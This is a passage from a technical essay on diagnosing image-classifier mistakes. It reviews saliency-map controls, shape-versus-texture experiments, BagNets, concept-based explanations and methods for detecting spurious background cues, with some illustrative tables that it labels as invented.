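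Both searches choose regions by nearly the same quantities that the insertion and deletion tests measure, so they should score best on these tests. This makes the size of their lead less impressive. The comparison on photographs also left out Grad-CAM.

More surprisingly, the ResNet-101 gave the true class an average probability of 0.61 at the best point in PhaseWin's sequence, although it had misclassified every full photograph. So hiding the right regions may correct many errors, as it does in the volcano example. But the search tries nearly a thousand altered versions of each photograph and keeps what raises the score, so it may also find odd combinations of fragments that happen to trigger the class. Running the same search for a class that is plainly absent would show how much chance alone can raise a score. Some of the apparent errors are probably mistakes in the labels. At the rate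 Guo found for a ResNet-50, about 560 of the 2,000 photographs would be mislabeled.

### Control maps

A map may highlight a region just because it stands out in the image. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (November 2026), Jaheen used controls that can detect this. Jaheen trained three kinds of convolutional network to tell malignant from benign lesions in mammograms and compared their maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the cancer in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of other views. Dense tissue is white on a mammogram, as many lesions are, so the lower rate for dense breasts could be due to the image, the classifier or the saliency method.

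One control map is made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the image from a slightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. Jaheen scored each map by the ratio of saliency per pixel in the lesion to that in the rest of the breast, expressed in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. The control scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions themselves were less conspicuous there. The drop was 0.86 bits for Grad-CAM and 1.27 bits for occlusion. After correction for multiple tests, only occlusion's drop was significantly larger than the control's.

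Another control is to compute the maps from networks with random weights. These maps showed no difference between dense and other breasts, so the gap seen with Grad-CAM depended on what the networks had learned. Jaheen also filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in score with the drop after filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere. The classifiers relied less on the lesions in dense breasts. Much of the gap in the maps arose because calcifications were more common in dense breasts and harder to locate with the maps.

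The same controls work for a single misclassified photograph. If the classifier-free map and the random-weight map both highlight the pale foreground, the highlight in the "sandbar" map is weak evidence that the network had learned to use the foreground. The network may still have used it, since a conspicuous region can also cause an error. Filling in the foreground, and then other regions of the same shape, tests this directly.

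### Maps for classes the network ruled out

A map can pass all these tests and still mislead a viewer who takes it as a sign that the model gave the class a substantial probability. The robustness that Selvaraju and colleagues saw in the tampered "airliner" photograph carries this risk, because Grad-CAM located two animals there even though VGG-16 had given them almost no probability.

This can happen because a class's probability depends on the other classes' logits as well as its own. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so "boxer", with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, was about 46 points behind "airliner". "Airliner" can gain a lead that large while the evidence for the dog remains. Suppose that tampering with the volcano photograph activates a third detector, which affects only a new class, "airliner", raising its logit to 50. The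 peak and strip detectors respond as before, so the "volcano" map still has 2 in each upper cell and 0.75 in each lower one, but the probability of "volcano" falls from 18% to about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

Each map therefore needs its class's logit and probability printed beside it. How high a map's raw values are also carries some information, which rescaling removes. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues made a map for each of a network's five best guesses. A map was correct if it located the object or, when the object was absent, stayed below a threshold, which counted as rejecting the guess. Grad-CAM was right 70.58% of the time, against 60.30% for an older contrastive method.

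To find the cause of the mistake on the tampered photograph, it would be better to cover the region that the "airliner" map highlights rather than study the dog and cat maps. If the network still predicts "airliner", that region alone does not account for the mistake.

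## Telling edges, textures and object parts apart

Even a map that passes the tests above may not show which feature the network responded to. In the Grad-CAM study, VGG-16 mislabelled a photograph of a coil as "vine snake". As with the pale foreground in the "sandbar" error, the same pixels contain several possible causes: the coil's winding outline, its surface, and one segment that looks like a snake's neck.

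To separate these possibilities, an investigator needs definitions that match changes one can make to a picture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles is a texture but a single bottle is not. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define texture more narrowly, as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and divide shape into global and local. The table adds edges and parts, and lists a change that weakens each cue.

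| Cue | Meaning | Change that weakens it | What mostly survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | A line where brightness or colour changes sharply | Blurring | Colour, rough layout |
| Local shape | The way edges join within a small area, as in a curve or corner | Cutting the image into small tiles and shuffling them | Texture, colour |
| Global shape | The outline and the arrangement of the parts | Shuffling large tiles | Parts, texture, colour |
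| Texture | A repeating pattern or fine surface detail, such as scales | Smoothing that preserves strong edges | Shape, colour |
| Part | A piece with a name, such as a head or handle | Covering it | The rest of the object |

No change in the table is clean. Blurring removes texture along with edges, and shuffling creates new edges where the tiles meet.

### Networks that score small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built a type of network that cannot use global shape at all. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 detectors replaced by 1 by 1 detectors, so that each value in the last layer depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores each patch separately for every class and averages the results:

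$$z_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} s_c(x_p)$$

Here P is the number of patches and s is the evidence for class c in patch p. A heatmap of these values is exact because the network computes its answer only from them. The cells of a Grad-CAM map can also add up to the score, but in an ordinary network each cell may depend on a large part of the photograph.

The order of the patches doesn't affect a BagNet's output. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. Even so, the version with 33-pixel patches had a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet. The version with 17-pixel patches reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, an early convolutional network that takes in the whole image.

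Sorting an image's patches by their evidence for the wrong class can explain a BagNet's mistake. Brendel and Bethge did this for four photographs that both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 had misclassified. The networks classified a photograph labelled "cleaver" as "granny smith", and its top patches showed pieces of green cucumber with edges like those of an apple. In a photograph of a thimble, the top patches looked like parts of a gas mask when viewed alone. Large letters in a "miniskirt" photograph led the networks to classify it as "book jacket". In the fourth photograph, a green blanket had a texture like guacamole.

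The heatmap shows exactly which patches raised the score, but not which features in them mattered. The cucumber patches contain a curved edge and a green surface, and either could have raised the score for "granny smith". Brendel and Bethge attributed the score to the edges after looking at the patches. Running the classifier on a grey copy of the photograph would test whether the colour mattered too.

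How far such explanations apply to an ordinary network depends on how much it behaves like a BagNet. One test uses the fact that a BagNet's patches don't interact. If the changes δ are far enough apart, making them all at once has the same effect as adding up their separate effects:

$$z(x) - z\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[z(x) - z(x + \delta_i)\big]$$

Brendel and Bethge replaced patches making up a quarter of each image with average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. VGG-16's logits correlated with BagNet-33's at 0.88. When an algorithm scrambled the photographs while keeping their local features, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

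BagNet heatmaps can also be used to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. Hiding the top 100 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, lowered VGG-16's average probability for its leading class to 0.19 when BagNet-33's heatmap selected the patches. Two methods with access to VGG-16's internals, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, lowered it to 0.25 and 0.16, and only DeepLIFT did better than BagNet-33. With BagNet-33's heatmap, the probability was still 0.29 for ResNet-50 and 0.39 for the deeper ResNet-152. A BagNet is therefore a good source of hypotheses about VGG-16's errors, but a weaker one for deeper networks.

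Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) tested such hypotheses directly in *Patch Shortcuts*. They trained a BagNet and a ResNet-50 to tell whether a street photograph contained a car. They then collected patches, such as trash cans and a curb, that contained no part of a car but gave the BagNet strong evidence for "car". They pasted each patch into its own photograph at 198 positions, one at a time. The ResNet-50's rate of false "car" answers rose from 10% to 20%.

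Pasting adds edges around the patch, so Rosenzweig and colleagues ran controls. The original patches changed the ResNet-50's answer to "car" at an average of 20.6 positions per photograph, compared with 11.9 for random patches without cars, 8.0 for patches filled with their average colour, and 5.3 for patches with their pixels shuffled. The pasted edges explain some of the effect but not most of it. The ResNet-50 also responded mainly to patches in the lower part of the photograph, where cars usually are, whereas a BagNet's response doesn't depend on position.

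### Masking the photograph with a sharper map

For a network that is not a BagNet, a sharper saliency map can at least help a viewer form a hypothesis about shape. *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) starts with a coarse map from the last convolutional layer and refines it with more detailed maps from earlier layers. At each step, it enlarges the current map, divides each value in the more detailed map by the average of its small block, and multiplies the two maps. The coarse map therefore still sets how much saliency each block receives, and the earlier layer only redistributes it within the block.

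Englebert and colleagues used the result as a mask on photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified, leaving only the highlighted parts visible. In one photograph, the visible part looks like a strawberry, which is what the network had predicted. In another, the mask brings out chainsaw-like features in a compass that the network had labelled "chainsaw".

Englebert and colleagues selected these two examples, leaving out mistakes between similar classes and mistakes that another object in the photograph could explain. The mask may also create part of the shape, because its border adds an outline that the photograph didn't have. Guided backpropagation has a related problem because its output resembles edges. Filling the visible area with a flat colour and rerunning the network would test whether the mask has this effect. If the score for "strawberry" stayed high, the mask's outline would be enough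 to produce it.

### The dispute over texture

Researchers disagree about whether convolutional networks rely mostly on one kind of cue. If the networks do, an investigator could check that cue first for every error.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures in which shape and texture disagree. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images from 16 categories. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and a ResNet-50 gave it a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant. Ten people and four networks classified the images. All four networks had correctly classified the original pictures of objects and textures, so they could recognize both cues separately. The result for each is the share

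$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where each n counts the answers that matched that cue. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The shares for the networks were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The formula leaves out answers that matched neither cue, which made up a substantial part of the total.

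Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, so the bias toward texture came largely from the training data, not from convolution. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version, which confirms that repainting removes most of the useful local cues.

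Burgert and colleagues argue that this experiment measured which cue stood out more, not which one the networks needed. They also object that the "texture" in the images often included colour and pieces of shape, such as the contours of a chair. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. And the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

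Their own experiment, published in September 2025, weakens one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. To weaken global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. They did the same with a 6 by 6 grid to weaken local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test with written category names instead of icons. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

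| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
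| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in texture bias and that older ones rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so training explains much of the difference between them. But MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, which are also convolutional, remained very sensitive to shuffled tiles.

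The comparison between shape and texture is less even than it looks in the table. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue their changes removed. With nearly the same settings as in the experiment, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the original texture by their measure, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The basic ResNet-50's scores of 80% and 28% therefore reflect removing about half the texture and about four-fifths of the shape. The model also lost 20% of its accuracy under the texture filter, compared with 2% for people, so the experiment doesn't show that texture was unimportant to it.

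Tile size matters too. On a 224-pixel photograph, tiles are 75 pixels wide in a 3 by 3 grid and 37 pixels wide in a 6 by 6 grid, so most of the damage came from breaking up structures between those sizes, which are closer to whole object parts than to single edges. A BagNet-33 does well on ImageNet with even smaller pieces, but it learned from intact photographs and its patches overlap. Shuffling cuts through features and creates new borders between tiles. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artifacts may affect the results, and that modern training may help partly because some of its image alterations resemble shuffling.

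The balance also varies by field. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets each of ordinary photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Shape mattered most for the ordinary photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. The networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

Even within ImageNet, where 88% of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture, some classes were clear exceptions. "Zebra", "spider's web" and "guacamole" depended unusually little on local shape, which fits the mistake with the green blanket. The class for the sidewinder, a snake, was among those that depended most on texture. So although shape matters more on average, an investigator shouldn't assume that the classifier labeled a coil "vine snake" because of its shape.

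Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, still treat texture bias as a known property of convolutional networks. They compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50 with a version whose detectors cover a wider area, which is supposed to favour shape. The modified network was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches and 2.1 points more accurate on silhouettes, but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues attribute the loss to weaker use of texture. However, the modified network was slightly better on a dataset of textures only, so it may have lost some other detail that distinguishes dog breeds.

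Geirhos used pictures with conflicting cues to test which cue a network follows when both are strong, as may happen when a blanket has the texture of guacamole. Burgert suppressed cues to test which ones a network needs to classify a picture correctly. Both groups started from pictures that networks classified correctly, so neither measured which cues cause ordinary mistakes.

### Explanations that name the feature

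Concept-based explanations try to identify the feature as well as its location. A concept here is a direction in a network's internal values that corresponds to something people can recognize, such as dirt or a wheel.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, find concepts without a list of names. They first gather the photographs to which the network gives a certain class, including those it gets wrong, and cut random crops from them. They run the crops through the network up to a late layer and store the values in a matrix A, with one row per crop. Then they split A into two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

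$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives how much of each concept is in one crop. To find out what a concept represents, a person looks at the crops with the largest amounts of it. If these crops have nothing obvious in common, the software can take the top 10% of them and repeat the process in an earlier layer, which splits the concept into simpler ones.

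To measure a concept's importance, the software multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the internal values and runs the rest of the network. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where Y is the class score and M with subscript ∼i stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the variation in the score that remains, on average, when only concept i varies.

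In the two-detector example, the concepts are the peak and the pale strip. The "sandbar" score is then m₁ + 6m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random numbers for the peak and the strip. The strip's index is 36/37, or 97%, and the peak's is 3%. The margin between "sandbar" and "volcano", −3m₁ + 4.5m₂, is better for explaining the error, and it gives the strip 69% and the peak 31%. The index doesn't show that the peak counted against "sandbar", so the investigator also has to check the direction of each effect.

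CRAFT makes a separate map for each concept. Fel and colleagues applied it to a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap does not explain this label. CRAFT found two main concepts, "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. The "ski pants" concept covered the legs of the spacesuit. ImageNet has no class for astronauts, so this is an error in which the true class is outside the vocabulary.

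People named the concepts by looking at crops, which can share colour, texture and shape all at once. The "ski pants" concept, for example, may have responded to folds in the fabric or to the shape of the legs. Fel and colleagues tested whether concepts were coherent by asking people to pick out the one crop in five that came from a different concept. The concepts were recognizable but often not obvious. Machine-learning experts picked the right crop 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing.

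Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, start with words instead. In this work from May 2026, they use CLIP to turn captions about each concept into a vector. They learn a linear map between the classifier's internal values and CLIP's, so that they can erase a concept from an image and run the rest of the classifier. For a single concept with a vector c of length one, their own method of erasure changes the internal values z to

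$$r = z - (c \cdot z)\,c$$

which leaves nothing in the direction of c. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the answer, with no concept that could be left out. An abductive explanation is a similarly minimal set that is enough to keep the answer when everything else is gone. In the two-detector example, the pale strip alone is both, since the error disappears without the strip and remains without the peak.

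This is closer to a causal test than a list of important detectors is, and it can reveal detectors that matter only in combination. Canizales and colleagues applied it to groups of images with the same error, including trucks that a ResNet-18 misclassified and satellite images of lakes that a VGG-19 labelled "pasture". One image can have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but in the groups they report in detail, ten or fewer explanations were usually enough to cover every image in the group.

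The method assumes that restoring an erased concept never changes the answer away from the original one. This avoids testing every combination, but the assumption can be wrong. The vocabularies had only 150 to 300 concepts, and explanations cannot include anything else. Some explanations also made little sense. When CLIP mistook satellite images of water for forest, one common explanation combined smoke, a rat and a duck. Such words may stand for a visual pattern that has no name in the vocabulary. For classifiers other than CLIP, the linear map can add more errors. A contrastive explanation only has to change the answer, so the investigator has to check whether the new answer is the true class.

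### Testing one error

The investigator can test any such hypothesis by weakening one cue inside the highlighted region and rerunning the network. The region should come from the contrastive map and extend slightly beyond the object, so that it includes the object's outline. The investigator should record the margin, which is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the true class.

1. Record both logits and the margin for the original photograph.
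2. Make one copy for each cue, changing only the region. Remove the colour, smooth the texture, shuffle the tiles, or cover one part.
3. Make the same change in another region of the same size and similar detail.
4. Rerun the network on every copy. For shuffling, repeat with different random orders and average the results.

The effect of a cue is then

$$E = m_{\text{elsewhere}} - m_{\text{region}}$$

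where each m is the margin after the change in that place. The subtraction removes some of the effect of the editing itself. The numbers in this table are invented, for a coil labelled "vine snake" with an original margin of 3.0.

| Change | "Vine snake" logit | "Coil" logit | Margin | Margin, changed elsewhere | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour removed | 13.6 | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
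| Texture smoothed | 13.0 | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Tiles shuffled | 10.1 | 9.7 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| One segment covered | 13.4 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The arrangement of the curves matters most here, and the single segment has little effect. Without the control region, shuffling would seem to account for 2.6 of the 3 points. The separate logits are also useful because they show that shuffling weakened the evidence for both classes, which the margin alone would not show.

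The investigator should also measure how much of each cue the change removed. For texture, Burgert and colleagues divide the image into small windows, compute the brightness variance in each, and compare the average variance before and after the change. For shape, they compare the edges before and after. If the smoothing left half the texture, the effect of 0.7 probably understates texture's role, and stronger smoothing is worth trying. Sawada and colleagues use L0 smoothing, which also flattens fine texture while keeping the main edges.

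Rotating each tile in place, instead of shuffling the tiles, is a second way to weaken the shape cue and helps separate its effect from artifacts. Rotation breaks the contours but keeps every piece of surface roughly where it was. If both changes reduce the margin by a similar amount, shape is a more likely cause than tile position. Comparing large tiles with small ones helps distinguish the effect of the overall winding form from that of the individual curves.

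The effects of weakening each cue separately may not add up to the margin. If either the texture or the outline is enough for "vine snake", weakening just one may change almost nothing, as in the occlusion example with sand and water, so the investigator should also weaken the cues in pairs. Making the same changes to images of correctly recognized vine snakes then shows whether the network normally relies on a cue for that class or did so only for the coil.

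## Checking for background cues and repeated errors

If the contrastive map is brightest outside the object, the next thing to test is the background. A typical background can become a spurious cue, which is a feature that occurs with a class in the training data but isn't part of the object. Errors caused by such a cue tend to recur wherever it appears. An error that recurs across images for the same reason is called a failure mode, and finding one is more useful than explaining a single mistake because one fix may remove many errors. The review panel estimated that spurious correlations caused about one in seven of ViT-3B's genuine ImageNet errors.

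### A jay in a wetland

An ImageNet classifier labelled a photograph of a jay "little blue heron". In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) explained this error with the phrase "wetland habitat" instead of a heatmap. Most training photographs of little blue herons show the bird in a wetland, so Yamauchi and colleagues concluded that the background had caused the error.

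Their method starts from the classifier's internal values for the photograph, z. A linear map h translates these into the values that CLIP, the image-text model, would use, so that software can measure how well any phrase t fits them. The method finds the direction in which z would have to move to fit the phrase better, and computes how fast the logit of class c rises along it:

$$v_t = \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sim}(h(z),t)}{\partial z}, \qquad \text{score}_c(t) = \nabla_z y^c \cdot \frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

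A language model wrote 100 of the 130 candidate phrases from the class name alone, and an image-text model wrote the other 30 from the class name and the photograph. "Wetland habitat" scored 0.059 for "little blue heron". Two older methods, which choose phrases by similarity, chose "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", but moving towards either phrase slightly lowered the heron logit.

This makes the wetland a plausible cause of the error, but the evidence is indirect. The method picks the phrase with the highest score, so that score can't also be used to test whether the phrase is the right explanation. Most of the candidates came from the name of the wrong class, which favours things typical of herons. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and many pictures of wetlands contain wading birds, so the direction for "wetland habitat" may include long legs as well as water. Colour may also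 have contributed, since many jays are blue, like the heron. Yamauchi and colleagues did not test the effect of the background by changing it and rerunning the classifier.

An investigator can do that by cutting out the bird and pasting it elsewhere. The numbers here are invented.

| Version of the photograph | "Little blue heron" logit minus "jay" logit |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 |
| Jay pasted onto another wetland | 1.6 |
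| Jay pasted onto a plain grey sky | −0.3 |
| Jay pasted onto woodland | −1.2 |
| Original wetland with the jay filled in | 2.4 |

Pasting the jay onto another wetland lowers the margin of "little blue heron" over "jay" by 0.4 points, partly because of the cut edges. Grey sky lowers it by another 1.9 points and changes the answer to "jay". Woodland lowers it by a further 0.9, probably because woodland is itself a cue for jays, so testing only on woodland would overstate the wetland's contribution. The last row shows that the wetland without any bird is enough to put "little blue heron" ahead of "jay". If the margin had stayed near 2 on every background, the bird's colour or shape would have been the better explanation.

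### Planting a background cue

With real photographs, nobody knows in advance which cue the network uses, so Adebayo and colleagues planted one in a 2020 study. They put every bird in a training set on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network with five convolutional layers to tell birds from dogs. When they showed it skies and bamboo forests without any animals, it labeled 97% of them as the animal paired with that background in training, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

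Adebayo and colleagues next compared maps from 15 methods with two versions of a correct map. The first gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The second weighted the first by the map the same method produced for the background alone. Average visual similarity to the second version, measured by SSIM, ranged from 0.78 for KernelSHAP to 0.98 for VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image. Random noise scored almost zero. They concluded that the maps reveal a background cue of this kind.

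The match with the plain mask was weaker. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad scored 0.075 and a squared version of SmoothGrad scored 0.063. The weighted version uses each method's own map, so a high score mainly shows that adding the animal hardly changed the map. This is still useful evidence, because the map should have changed if the network relied on the animal. The 15 methods did not include Grad-CAM.

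The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared maps of the same animal photograph from two networks, one trained with its correct label and one with the wrong label. The maps were similar for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. The animal is in the same place whatever its label, so a map that locates it can look the same for both networks. An investigator who suspects that bad training labels caused an error should check the labels directly.

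Maps can also look sensible when the network wasn't trained on that kind of image. For small pictures of clothing, VarGrad maps from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet had an SSIM of 0.87 but a rank correlation of only 0.03 with maps from a network trained on clothing. Both sets of maps showed the outlines of the clothes, but their rankings of pixels by importance were almost unrelated.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and the maps, and rated whether they would recommend selling the model from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

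| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with a background cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the model with the background cue, most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected the model trained with wrong labels more firmly, but overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong. They also relied on the predictions to reject a model with re-initialized weights and one tested on unfamiliar breeds. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely on predictions less when they can't judge the answer themselves. Few people can check a diagnosis from an X-ray, for example, as easily as most can tell a poodle from a beagle.

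### Cues that nobody suspects

The sky and bamboo were easy to recognise in a map because the researchers had put them in the images. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined whether maps would help someone who did not know what to look for. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight blur of the background.

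To confirm that a network relied on cue q for class j, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched:

$$\text{cue score} = P\big(\text{answer is } j \text{ after adding } q \mid \text{answer was not } j \text{ before}\big)$$

Networks above 0.85 counted as reliant on the cue, and those below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal. The table gives the SSIM results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate the stage of bone growth.

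| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network's map and the tag's position | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map and the tag's position | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks' maps, images with the tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Both networks' maps, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

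The maps matched the tag fairly well for the network that relied on it, but nearly as well for a normal network that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient even scored higher for the normal network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Adding the tag to other images, or removing it, is a far better test.

On images without the tag, the maps couldn't highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods don't reliably reveal an unknown cue. Their similarity figures for these images are less clear-cut, because low similarity means the two networks' maps did differ. But an investigator usually has only one network and so can't compare maps. The maps were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew about the cue, because blur has no outline and covers the same pixels as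 the background.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned only some of them about possible cues. Participants with SmoothGrad maps gave the model that relied on a cue a median rating of 3 out of 5, whether or not they had been warned. Only the group that had been warned and given scores for named concepts instead of maps rejected the model.

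Adebayo and colleagues advise drawing maps for images that contain the suspected cue, using the class associated with that cue as the target. Someone diagnosing an error often meets both conditions automatically. If the wetland caused the jay's misclassification, the photograph contains the wetland, and the predicted class is the one associated with it. Errors caused by a missing cue are harder to diagnose because a map can't highlight something absent from the image. For example, a classifier may fail to recognise a heron in a car park because there is no water.

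Birchfield (2026), in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a small experiment that covers both situations. Birchfield trained a network to tell cats from cars with 300 photographs of each, then trained a second one after adding a white square, 5 by 5 pixels, to the top left corner of every car photograph. The first network's accuracy was 86.5% on ordinary test photographs and 83.5% on those with the square. The second network reached 98.0% on photographs with the square but only 63.0% on ordinary ones. Birchfield then counted how many saliency maps had their brightest point inside the square.

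| Network | Test photographs | Input gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | With the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without the square | 56% | 92% |

These results are much more favourable than those for the hospital tag. The normal network gave no false alarms, and Grad-CAM usually peaked in the corner even when it was empty. One reason may be that the square was always in the same place, so the network could learn to respond to that position. The measures also differ, since a peak can fall outside the tag even when the map as a whole resembles the tag's outline. Birchfield tested only one small network of each kind on one pair of classes, and knew which 25 pixels to check. Still, an unsuspecting viewer who saw dozens of maps peak in the same empty corner would have good reason to investigate,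 though a single map would be easier to dismiss.

### Grouping the maps

A person could look through thousands of maps for such patterns but could easily miss rare ones. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups before a person looks at them. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

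SpRAy draws a map for every image of interest by relevance propagation and shrinks the maps to one small size. It then measures how similar each pair of maps is. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula for maps h and a width σ:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad L = I - D^{-1}S$$

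S is the table of similarities between maps, often keeping only each map's nearest neighbours, and D holds its row totals. The eigenvalues of L, sorted from the smallest, show how many groups there are. Suppose two maps are bright on the bird and two on the water. Maps of the same kind have a similarity of 1, maps of different kinds have 0.1, and each map's similarity to itself is left out. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The large jump (the eigengap) comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two groups. An ordinary clustering program can use the matching eigenvectors to assign the maps to groups, and a person then looks at a few examples from each.

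Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors and trained on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC. The maps for "horse" fell into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, and another hurdles and other signs of a riding event. The other two highlighted a line of text naming the photograph's source, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this text. Cutting it out greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

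SpRAy also found a cue that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. A neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs needed square inputs, so software had padded the edges of each picture. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it, so changing the padding strongly affected its predictions. This is the best evidence here that maps can expose an unsuspected cue, although it required maps for a whole dataset and a test on altered images.

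A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), uses the eigengap to rank classes so that people can start with those whose maps fall into the most distinct groups. Open software now covers the main steps. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes a workflow in which Zennit computes the maps and CoRelAy groups them.

For the jay, an investigator would take every photograph that the network labels "little blue heron", correctly or not, and group their maps. If the maps in one group highlight water, the investigator can compare that group's error rate with the rates in the others. Sensible maps in the other groups don't rule out that the network relies on water, because, as Delzer and Bender point out, those images may not contain the cue.

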